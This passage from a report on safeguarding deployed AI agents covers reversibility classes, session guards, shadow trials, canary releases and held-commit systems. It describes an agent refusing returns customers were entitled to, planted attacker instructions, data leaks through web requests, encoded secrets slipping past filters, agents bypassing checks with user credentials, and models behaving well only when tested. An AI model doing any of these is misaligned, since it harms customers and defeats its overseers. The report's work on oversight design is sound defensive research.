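| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 34 | 30 |

All 30 restorable tools that didn't match moved to a stricter class. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change or who could reverse it. This matters because the "restorable" label lets an agent change things without asking. Before relying on the label, an operator should test the undo in the system where the agent will work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, for example, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

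### When reversible steps add up to an irreversible one

Labelling actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose an agent switches off nightly backups, which it can switch on again at any time. Two days later it overwrites the product catalogue, which staff would normally restore from the previous night's backup. Each action looks reversible on its own, but the newest backup is two days old, so everything staff have added to the catalogue since then is lost.

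Leaks can happen in a similar way. Suppose an agent reads a customer's file and then opens a web page. Neither step changes any records, but a web address can contain data, so the request can send the customer's details to whoever runs the site. The Model Context Protocol post uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Users often combine tools from several servers, so a label on one tool can't show whether a session has all three.

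Waghmare and Sufi address this with a session guard. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. They tested it on 2,158 recorded runs of agents using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, the test's designers had planted an attacker's instructions. The other 1,209 were harmless. Waghmare and Sufi counted the points in the records where each policy would have required approval, without running the agents again.

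The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could link it to a particular action.

| Policy | Attack-linked actions held for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in the harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught all 29 attack-linked actions, while the simple rule of asking before every write caught 18. The 11 extra catches all depended on treating a web request as a possible leak, and without that assumption the guard caught only 18 as well. An earlier version that treated every web visit as irreversible also caught all 29, with 1,911 approval requests in the harmless runs. The improvement therefore came from asking about web requests rather than from tracking what the agent had already read. The 29 actions are a small, selected group, and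 holding an action only helps if the person who sees the request refuses it.

Sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of interruptions. Both the guard and the simple rule would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. Backing up files beforehand, so that some changes could be undone, would have removed only one request across all the harmless runs. Most of these runs were customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies, where restoring a file can't reverse a booking or a return. Backups might remove more requests for an agent that mainly edits files or server settings.

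### Searching for an undo

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each action a score between 0 and 1 instead of a class. Their system, POLAR, looks for a way to reverse an action before the agent takes it:

1. An expert writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses or compensates for it, how confident the expert is and how much would be lost.
2. When the agent requests a change, POLAR reads the current state of the database and searches these notes for steps that would undo it.
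3. Each undo step gets a score. An exact reversal scores the expert's confidence, and a step that only compensates scores confidence × (1 − loss). If the action has no undo, the score is 0.
4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. If this is below 0.80, POLAR blocks the action.

For example, a compensating step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and just passes. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks the action. The search uses the current state, so the same tool can pass one time and fail another. A reviewer can also see the proposed undo next to the request. But POLAR doesn't try out the undo, and the result depends on the quality of the expert's notes.

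Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Task reward, a score for how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models often did worse with POLAR. The largest fall was on the shop tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

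On the shop tasks, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have been entitled to request. Low reversibility is a good reason to ask the customer or delay the action, but a weak reason to refuse it. POLAR can also ask for consent, but Kang and colleagues don't have reliable results for that version.

Even the airline improvement may have little to do with the search. In another test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals. None of the airline's tools had one, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from acting. The study also didn't measure harm, so it can't show how much damage POLAR prevented.

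### Ten actions of the retail company's agent

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's classes to the invented retail company. The company first classifies each action by its worst plausible effect, and lowers the class only when it has a reason to.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a server log | No effect | Nothing changes |
| Open a supplier's web page | No effect, but irreversible once the agent has read company data, unless the site is on the approved list | The request could carry data out |
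| Change a server setting | Restorable | The company has saved the old value, and the agent may write it back |
| Put an order on hold | Restorable until the next dispatch | Staff can release the order before it is late |
| Order extra server capacity | Compensable | The company can cancel for a known fee |
| Restart the checkout server | Hard to recover | Customers can't pay while it is down |
| Refund an order | Hard to recover | Getting the money back needs the customer's cooperation |
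| Run a query on the order database | No effect for an approved look-up, otherwise irreversible | The class depends on the text of the query |
| Delete an old database table | Irreversible, or restorable after a confirmed backup | Only a copy made beforehand can bring it back |
| Email a customer | Irreversible | The customer may have read it |

The company's earlier hourly table had no row for actions that are hard to recover, so the company would have to add one and move restarts there from the restorable row. The hourly table also omitted rare actions, such as deleting a table, because they don't happen in a typical hour. The refund is a borderline case. *CoAgent* treats all payments as unrecoverable, but a person has to approve the refund whichever class it is in.

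The class of the database query depends on its arguments, the details that the agent fills in when it calls the tool. A query that begins with SELECT, the database command for looking something up, can also call a function that changes data, so it isn't safe to allow every SELECT query. Waghmare and Sufi recommend describing the safe forms narrowly and keeping the stricter class for everything else. For example, the company could allow a query that looks up one order by its number and require approval for any other query.

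The software must copy the table and confirm that the copy exists before it lets the agent delete the original. If the copy fails, the deletion is irreversible again and a person has to authorise it. The agent's own credentials shouldn't be able to delete the backup. The lower class applies only to the table itself, so it doesn't cover a deletion that triggers messages to customers or changes in another system.

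The company has to recheck these classes when its tools or business change. If orders leave the warehouse at 5 p.m., staff have eight hours to release an order that the agent wrongly put on hold at 9 a.m. If the warehouse starts dispatching every hour, they have less than an hour, even though neither the agent nor the tool has changed.

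## Trying an agent in shadow and releasing it in stages

The classes show how hard a mistake by the retail company's agent would be to repair, but not how often the agent makes one. To find out, the company can first run the agent on real work without letting its actions take effect, then let it handle a small share of the work for real. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same order and advises against full release until the team has tested its monitoring and its method for returning to the old version.

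### Running the agent without its effects

A shadow trial of the retail company's agent would work like this:

1. Every alert or customer request that reaches the staff also goes to the shadow agent.
2. The agent looks things up with read-only credentials and requests tool calls as it would in normal use.
3. Software between the agent and its tools records each call that would have an external effect, and either blocks it or sends it to a test copy.
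4. Staff handle the real request as usual, without seeing what the agent chose.
5. The company compares the two sets of decisions and applies a standard that it fixed before the trial.

Software engineers have long tested new versions this way. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes traffic teeing, which sends the new version a copy of each request but discards its answers, so users get answers only from the production system. A dark launch similarly runs a new feature on live requests before users can see it.

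The copy and the original must not share anything that either can change. In an example from Google's guide, they share a cache (a store of recent answers), and the doubled traffic makes the new version look faster than it is. The guide also warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could charge real customers. Restricting the shadow agent's credentials is therefore safer than instructing it not to change anything. Its web access needs restricting too.

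Blocking a call is simpler than redirecting it to a test copy, but an agent that receives an error will often try another route that it wouldn't have needed in real use. A test copy that accepts the change makes the trial more realistic. The company discards the copy afterwards, unlike the shadow copies of files that some systems later merge into the originals.

Shadow trials often expose problems in the surrounding business. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without anyone knowing. Shadow trials can also expose a fault on the first day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that monitors a production agent for made-up content. On its first shadow run, the program raised a false alarm about star ratings that were repetitive for a legitimate reason, and it would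 have done so daily. The developers fixed the fault that day, and the program then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That is encouraging, but a program that raised a false alarm on an average of one day in nine would still have about a 5% chance of going 26 days without one.

### Setting the standard for release

A high rate of agreement between an agent and the people or software it would replace can mean very little. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a shadow trial of Nous, a safety checker for agents, alongside an older set of rules. Over 11 days and 30,204 calls, the two agreed 99.47% of the time. The important results came from the other 161 calls, where Nous flagged 157 that the old rules had allowed and wrongly blocked four. The developer reviewed a sample of the 157, judged them to be real catches, and made Nous the main checker. This result is less convincing because the developer knew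 Nous's verdicts during the review.

At the logistics company SF Express, auditors continued to review every damage case while a new system suggested answers. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, report that the system ran for 22 days on 3,349 cases and scored between 77% and 80% on three sets of labelled cases. Because most cases deserve approval, approving everything would have scored 75% to 77%. On the set reserved for testing, the system scored 77.3% and approving everything scored 76.6%. The system caught some cases that deserved rejection, all of which would have been missed by approving everything. The auditors could see the system's suggestions, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The deployed version consisted of fixed rules in ordinary code, so the trial is a better guide to running such a comparison than to how well language models perform.

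People don't always agree with each other either. If two employees separately handle the same 100 refund requests and agree on 90, the company shouldn't expect an agent to match either of them on 99. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) applies this idea to software that helps fill home-care shifts. The paper compares a small model's agreement with a large model to how consistently the large model agrees with itself, and it also requires an evaluation by people who don't know which model produced each answer.

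The standard also has to cover results between a clear pass and a clear failure. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) uses three groups of tests. A new version is released only if it passes every check in all three. If it passes fewer than 60% of the checks in any group, the release is cancelled. Anything in between goes to a person.

The retail company should set a separate standard for irreversible actions, because bad emails would barely change an average in which only six of every 120 effects are emails. If reviewers find no bad email among 299 drafts, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are bad. At six emails an hour, the agent would take about 50 hours to produce those drafts.

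### After the first different choice

The main weakness of a shadow trial appears when the agent chooses differently from the staff. Suppose the checkout server slows down, and an engineer gives it more memory while the shadow agent asks to restart it. The live logs then reflect the extra memory. Nobody knows what the restart would have done, so the agent's next decision has to be based on either an invented response to the restart or logs that follow from the engineer's choice.

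Simulated trading has the same problem. A trading program can place pretend orders at live prices, but other traders never see them. A real order for 10,000 shares would use up the cheapest offers and might move the price.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly the two paths separate. Gonuguntla took records of one model fixing software, rebuilt the environment at a chosen step and let a different model continue. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of runs, compared with 6% to 35% when the original model continued. After an early switch, the old record remained valid for only 3% to 8% of the later steps.

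Gonuguntla also used old records to predict whether each switch would lead to a successful fix. In five cases, either the predicted or the actual result was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. The models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, so this is weak evidence about outcomes, but the evidence that the paths separate is much stronger.

One solution is to stop scoring at the first difference, return the agent to the real record and ask for its next decision. This fairly tests many separate decisions, but not whether the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

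If the agent works in a sandbox, its operator can save the state and resume the agent from that point. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test two stricter approval rules, each of which would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. The researchers would accept a rule only if they were confident that the agent broke the sandbox's safety policy in at most 25% of runs and still completed enough of its tasks. They couldn't judge either rule from existing logs of 7,200 runs, because the logs contained no refusals.

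| | Harm rate possible from the logs | Predicted by running from saved states | Measured live |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 24% to 35% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second rule | 10% to 45% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Like the live test, the runs from saved states led the researchers to reject the first rule and accept the second. These runs needed about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to decide on both rules. The saving disappears when the model changes. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the researchers would have had to run it from the beginning. The method also doesn't work for steps outside the sandbox, such as sending an email to a customer.

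### Inventing the tools' replies

Another way to get around the first difference is to have a language model simulate the tools. ToolEmu (2023) did this to look for dangerous behaviour without building a test environment for every tool. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives its false-positive rate as 31.2%, meaning that almost a third of the failures it flagged weren't genuine. The same review found that tests in more realistic environments consistently record more unsafe behaviour, so emulation may also miss real problems.

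Newer emulators can draw on more information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the emulator can search a database of past tool calls and their replies, among other aids. The researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the emulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about as often as if the model were guessing.

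Emulators can also be ordinary code. *MCP-Persona* (2026) explored how 14 tools from the workplace app Lark behave, imitated them in code and checked the code against 50 records of real use. On two measures of text similarity, its replies were about three times as close to the real ones as those of an emulator built from the documentation alone. That emulator tended to return generic error messages.

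An emulator's response can look realistic and still be wrong. If the shadow agent cancels an order, the emulator may confirm the cancellation when the real warehouse would have refused because the parcel had already left. *Gecko* (2026) tested how much such errors affect the verdict on a task. An automated judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of failures with both. An emulator therefore seems useful for finding problems to investigate, but an operator shouldn't use it alone to approve an irreversible action.

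An agent might also behave differently if it can tell that its actions have no real effect. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that, on 320 pairs of tasks, the rate at which models pretended to have used a tool differed by only 2.2 percentage points between real and simulated tools. But cues can affect other behavior. When Zhao and colleagues told their agent that a gate would check its actions, it gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more than expected from logs of unannounced runs. Neither experiment covers a model that deliberately behaves well during tests. The retail company should keep any mention of the trial out of the agent's instructions, and if the shadow results are good, it should move to a small live release before any wider one.

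### Releasing to a small share of the work

During a canary release, the old version keeps handling most of the work while the new version handles the rest. Both should run during the same hours, because otherwise the effects of a busy Monday can look like a fault in the software. *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to the widely used release tool Spinnaker, also recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the new one and giving both the same amount of traffic, so that only the version differs.

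An agent's operator should divide the work between versions by whole task or by customer. If one version starts a refund and the other finishes it, nobody can tell which caused a mistake.

Large software companies automate the decision to continue a release. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google does it. A release tool puts the new version on part of a service, then calls the analysis service, CAS, which compares it with the old version on measures such as crashes and failed requests. If any check fails, the overall result is a fail. Depending on the result, the release tool can widen the release, withdraw it or alert a person. CAS evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, far more than people could have approved.

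Some teams still ignored a failed verdict from CAS and released broken software. CAS also learns what is normal from earlier releases, so a team that keeps retrying a dangerous change can teach the system to accept it. Davidovič and Beyer think CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They report that teams that don't use it have noticeably more of them, though those teams may differ in other ways. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*.

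Automatic withdrawal is less effective for an agent than for a website. Returning to the old version stops the new one from making more mistakes, but *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't reverse the external effects the new version has already had. Staff still need a record of those effects and a way to undo or compensate for them. The paper also calls for an explicit stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop. If the agent changes itself during the canary, each changed version normally has to start again as a new candidate.

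### How long the canary has to run

The retail company's agent produces 120 external effects an hour, so a 5% canary produces six an hour. Suppose the new version gets 1 effect in 100 wrong. The chance that *n* effects contain no mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at 69 effects. It therefore takes about 11.5 hours for the fault to have an even chance of appearing, and much longer for rarer faults.

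| Share of effects that go wrong | Even chance of a mistake after | 95% chance after | Chance of one within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 hours | 5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11.5 hours | 50 hours | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 days | 3 weeks | 25% |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the typical advice to release to 5% or 10% of traffic and watch for 24 to 48 hours. That is plenty for a busy website, but at this company a 24-hour canary at 5% would miss a 1-in-100 fault almost a quarter of the time. Irreversible actions are even harder to test, because the canary would send only one email every 3 hours and 20 minutes. It would need to run for nearly ten days to have an even chance of showing a fault that affects 1 in 100 emails.

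The canary limits the damage done before anyone notices the fault. If detection takes eight hours, a full release makes about ten mistakes in that time, while the canary makes half a mistake on average. The canary doesn't reveal the fault after fewer effects, though, and a full release would reach 69 effects in 35 minutes.

These figures also assume that somebody recognises the mistake. If the old version makes mistakes too, a single error doesn't show that the new one is worse. Suppose the old version gets 1 effect in 200 wrong and the new one 1 in 100. A standard statistical test would need about 4,700 effects from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six effects an hour, that would take more than a month.

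Unlike Google, a small company can have people check everything the canary does. At 20 seconds each, checking 144 effects a day would take 48 minutes. The company could also increase the canary's share faster for some kinds of action than others, moving quickly to half of all settings changes while keeping emails at 5%.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Even a tiny canary release will reveal a fault that occurs nearly every time. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update without a canary release. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024).

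CrowdStrike's sensor is security software that works deep inside Windows. The company already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. But according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update the company released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July contained only configuration data, which told the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for. Such data didn't go through the same stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but couldn't repair the ones that had crashed.

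CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update whose template defined 21 inputs when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor had never had to read it. The July update required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the update because the validator was also written for 21 inputs. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, which helped persuade the company that this one was safe.

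One of the review's six findings is that every such update should have a staged rollout. CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage followed by successively larger groups, with time between them to collect data. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers, the update would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million, provided that CrowdStrike noticed the crashes before widening the release. Staging slows down a channel that exists to respond quickly to new attacks. But computers crashed soon after receiving the update, so a short wait would probably have been enough.

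A company that runs agents could easily make the same mistake. It might test a new model for weeks, then change the agent's instructions or a tool's description for every customer at once because it considers that mere configuration. Changing one sentence of the instructions can alter the agent's behavior, just as changing the model can, so it should go through the same stages.

### Agents released in stages

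Few reports of agents going through these stages include numbers so far, and most of those concern agents with limited powers. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on agents that help run networks and computer systems. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes.

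One of the more detailed reports is *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent at the bank Nubank that answers questions about card deliveries and can send a replacement card. Nubank first scored each variant on test conversations and dropped the unpromising ones. It launched ten others at 1% of traffic each, then increased their share. Customer satisfaction with the AI rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who solved their problem without a person rose by 29 points. The starting version could only search for information or transfer the customer, so some of the gain came from letting the agent do more.

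Variants that made fewer mistakes in the offline tests also did better with customers, which suggests testing before release was worthwhile. But these results measure service, and an agent can satisfy most customers while occasionally doing something harmful. Nubank also has far more traffic than most companies. At the retail company, a 1% canary would produce 1.2 effects an hour, and it would take more than two days to have an even chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 of 100 effects.

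## Holding outside effects until a commit point

Delayed commit holds each email an agent writes until the commit point, when the email is released. People and software can check it before then, while the agent carries on with other work. A canary release limits how many customers get a bad email, but the emails it sends can't be recalled.

The hold gives an irreversible action a reversal window. Suppose an email waits in the staging area for 15 minutes. If a reviewer opens it after eight minutes, takes two minutes to decide and cancels it in a few seconds, the timing condition is met with almost five minutes to spare.

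### How Cordon checks a whole task

Cordon, which Chen and colleagues presented in June 2026, intercepts an agent's tool calls and treats all the calls that serve one task as a single transaction. It works as follows:

1. Local changes, such as writing or deleting files, go to a shadow copy. The agent sees these changes when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
2. Actions aimed at the outside world go into an outbox, a list of effects waiting for release. Each entry records the destination, the content and whether the agent has the authority to send it. It also carries an identifier that helps prevent a duplicate after a crash.
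3. Cordon records which tool results fed into which later results, files and messages.
4. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the whole task. If it passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the waiting messages.

The rule for committing a transaction T is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

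A task may commit only if it satisfies the constraints Cₜ, all its external effects (E) are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its local writes (W) and deletions (D). The constraints are what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the organisation's policy allows. The subscript *t* shows that they can change over time. If the user withdraws the agent's authority halfway through a task, the check uses the updated constraints.

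Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agent diagnosing an outage. The agent reads the application's logs, which contain an API key, a kind of password for programs. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step looks harmless, because the agent needs the logs, summaries are routine and the engineers expect a message. But together the steps can leak the key into a chat channel.

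Cordon's records link the log to the summary and the summary to the Slack message. Since the log contains a secret and the channel isn't authorized to receive it, the message fails the check. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key would catch an exact copy but could miss one the agent had encoded. But a summary with no trace of the key still counts as derived from the log, so a strict policy could hold up many harmless messages.

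### What the tests of Cordon found

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent committed a policy violation in all 45. Simplified versions of the existing defences, such as prompt guards and output filters, stopped 14 violations, missed 26 and detected five only after they had taken effect. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command also changed the settings for remote logins. This change wasn't visible in the request but appeared in the shadow copy.

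The comparison favours Cordon because its developers designed the workflows around violations that emerge over several steps. The tests also used only one kind of defence at a time, so a company that combines several might stop more than 14. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% in both cases on the other), so Cordon doesn't seem to have scored 45 by blocking everything. All these tests used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

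The effect on speed depended on what happened at the commit point:

| Policy at the commit point | Mean task time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 seconds | – |
| Approve every commit | 31.35 seconds | +22.7% |
| Reject risky commits | 23.64 seconds | −7.5% |
| A mixture of the two | 31.12 seconds | +21.8% |

Rejecting risky commits saved time because it cut those tasks short, so a company whose tasks are mostly harmless shouldn't expect to save as much. Approving everything added 5.8 seconds per task, including the wait for approval. A person could hardly read a summary of the task in that time, so careful review would take longer.

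In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back local changes, and the interrupted task could resume every time. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 stray differences in the files, and none of the tasks could resume. A more thorough Git clean-up allowed 12 to resume. Cordon does more bookkeeping beforehand, so failing, rolling back and checking took longer overall than with Git (179 milliseconds against 100 to 111). These timings apply only to changes in the shadow copy, not to recovery after effects have been released.

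Cordon also can't guarantee anything about tools whose effects it can't detect. For example, an unsupported plug-in might contact an outside service without going through the outbox. Cordon either blocks such tools or records that the task has crossed the boundary.

### When an effect may settle

Cordon's rule applies to a single task. If several agents work on the same records, an email can pass its own check and still be wrong because another agent hasn't finished. Atomix, the transaction system by Mohammadi and colleagues, adds a condition for this case.

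Atomix gives each transaction a number that fixes its place in the order of work. For every resource, such as a customer's order, it also keeps a marker called a frontier. A frontier of 8 means that every transaction numbered below 8 that touches the order has finished. A transaction T with the number e(T) may settle only when:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change

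Suppose transaction 7 is cancelling an order while transaction 8 prepares an email confirming the order's delivery address. Atomix holds the email until transaction 7 goes through or fails. If it goes through, transaction 8 has relied on an out-of-date record, so Atomix aborts it without sending the email and tries again with the new record. Atomix also closes each transaction to further reads and effects before applying the rule, because otherwise the list of resources could grow after the check.

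Mohammadi and colleagues tested the hold on 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because an earlier step had failed. Atomix sent none of them, and it sent all 500 valid emails in a matching test. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of the invalid emails. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the invalid emails. A tool's class determines whether its actions are held, so the hold is reliable only when tools are classified correctly.

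The prototype runs on a single machine, and a stuck agent can delay other agents' effects on the same record until it times out. Mohammadi and colleagues also acknowledge that Atomix can't release several irreversible effects simultaneously. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only report which one got through. A designer can reduce the damage by choosing the order, for instance by having the software make a refund before it releases the email confirming it.

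### Tying an approval to what the person reviewed

An approval can also fail to match what the software later does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 such faults that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command with different arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one case, the product would run an approved script even after someone had rewritten it.

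Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose storing each approval as a record that software must check immediately before acting. Their main example is a coding agent whose changes need approval before they join a protected code base. The reviewer looks at the changes, the test results and the relevant policies. The software then merges the changes only if four conditions hold:

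1. The task followed a path that included the right kind of approval. A change to login code might need a different reviewer from a change to the documentation.
2. The decision was based on the policy version and past approval records that the software fixed when the transaction began.
3. The content is exactly what the reviewer approved. The software compares hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the content does. If the reviewer edited the content, the record covers the original, the edit and the result.
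4. Any reuse of an earlier decision has its own new record, and the evidence and the reviewer's credentials still qualify. An automatic rule that replaces the reviewer must pass its own declared checks.

Only the software that makes this check should hold the credential for merging. Otherwise the agent could skip the check and merge the changes itself. Many coding agents can use the user's own credentials when they run commands, so a company would have to remove that access first.

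Under the second condition, if the company tightens its policy during a long hold, the software still applies the older version to the waiting change. To apply the new policy, the company would have to cancel the waiting transactions and restart them. Cordon's rule, by contrast, uses the constraints in force at the commit point.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying 271,035 records of people reviewing code, translations and writing suggestions. Reusing a decision whenever the recorded context matched would have avoided only 0.9% of the code reviews. It would have avoided 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, but about 38% of those reused decisions differed from the person's actual decision. When a rule let supposedly low-risk translations skip review, the disagreement rate was roughly 63% among the extra cases it let through. Disagreement doesn't prove an error,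 but these figures are a reason for caution in treating one approval as permission for similar cases.

The researchers didn't run the design in a live system. The design's records can show what a reviewer approved and under which policy, but not whether the reviewer was right.

### How much to hold together

The simplest design checks and releases each action separately. This keeps waits short, but would miss a leak like the one in the Slack example, where the evidence is spread over several steps. Checking a whole task together avoids this, but every effect then has to wait for the slowest step, and an operations agent that runs all day may never reach a natural end.

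Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that each unit be the smallest piece of work whose effects have to settle together, which is usually one phase of the agent's work. For the invented retail company, a sensible unit would be one customer's request or one server alert.

Larger units also go out of date more easily. Suppose each fact has a 2% chance of changing while the work is on hold. An email that relies on one fact then has a 2% chance of going out of date. If a task relies on 20 unrelated facts, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The company would have to redo about a third of these tasks, or release them knowing that something had changed.

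### Release on approval or on silence

With release on approval, the system holds an effect until a person approves it. With release on silence, the system releases the effect when the review window ends unless someone has objected. If nobody looks, release on approval delays the effect, while release on silence may let a mistake through.

*Right to History* (2026) describes a control layer for agents that rejects a held action if nobody approves it in time. If a person approves the action, the software checks the agent's permissions again, since they may have changed during the hold. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) recommends tying each approval to a hash of the exact tool call and giving it an expiry time, so that nobody can use it later for something else. He also suggests letting agents open pull requests freely, since the change doesn't affect the live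 system until a person merges it. Software teams can then use tools they already have to release changes only on approval, although his paper contains no measurements.

The difference between the two rules depends on how many items people read and how well they read them. Suppose reviewers open 70% of held emails before the window ends and recognise half of the bad ones they open. Release on silence then stops 35% of bad emails. Release on approval stops 50%, because unread emails stay in the outbox until someone reads them. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the bad emails they opened, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the figures would be 9.5% and 13.6%, so requiring approval gains little when people approve out of habit.

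The retail company can't use release on silence for everything. Under Waghmare and Sufi's policy, a person must authorise any irreversible action, and silence doesn't count as authorisation. A free-text email should therefore wait for approval, but the company could release a compensable email on silence, such as one that gives a delivery date in a fixed template. If nobody is on duty at night, release on silence only delays emails by 15 minutes and provides no human oversight, so the company should either staff the queue or switch to approval.

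The timing condition sets the minimum length of the window. If staff look at the outbox every ten minutes and need up to three minutes to decide and cancel, the window has to be longer than 13 minutes. A 15-minute window leaves a two-minute margin. The company can't lengthen the window indefinitely, because customers need the information and the facts keep changing. It also has to measure whether reviewers reach held items in time.

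How long a change can be held also depends on where it is held. EffectMatch, a system described in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), can hold a change inside a database transaction and inspect it before it becomes permanent. To keep the inspection accurate, it locks the relevant tables until the change commits or rolls back. That is fine for a quick automatic check, but a 15-minute lock could stop the rest of the company from working. For a wait that long, it is better to store the request outside the transaction and check the records again at release.

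### When held work goes stale

*Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that an approval can be sound when someone gives it but invalid by the time the software acts on it. Cancelling held work if anything has changed since the approval is safe, but it throws away a lot of good work.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much. They set up 16 kinds of infrastructure task in a database and changed the data just before each action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, such as a withdrawn approval. Others were harmless, such as a new entry in an audit field. They then compared several checks on 1,600 harmless changes:

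| Check before release | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
| Has the version number of this record changed? | 80% |
| Do the conditions that make the action safe still hold? | 0% |

All three checks prevented every unsafe action that the listed conditions covered. The third check seems clearly best for hazards on its list, but it missed all five that Zheng and colleagues tried outside the list. In one, the agent deleted a file that another job had just started to use. The version check caught three of the five. A designer might therefore check conditions for simple, well-understood actions and use version numbers for the rest.

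The software should record the version number itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. Some models had written a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations of why the software had blocked an action, in cases where trying again was always unsafe. The models tried again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. An up-to-date copy reduced this to 26.6%, and adding the failed condition and the value that caused the failure reduced it to 1.6%. The software would have blocked the repeated attempts anyway, but a clear explanation saves work.

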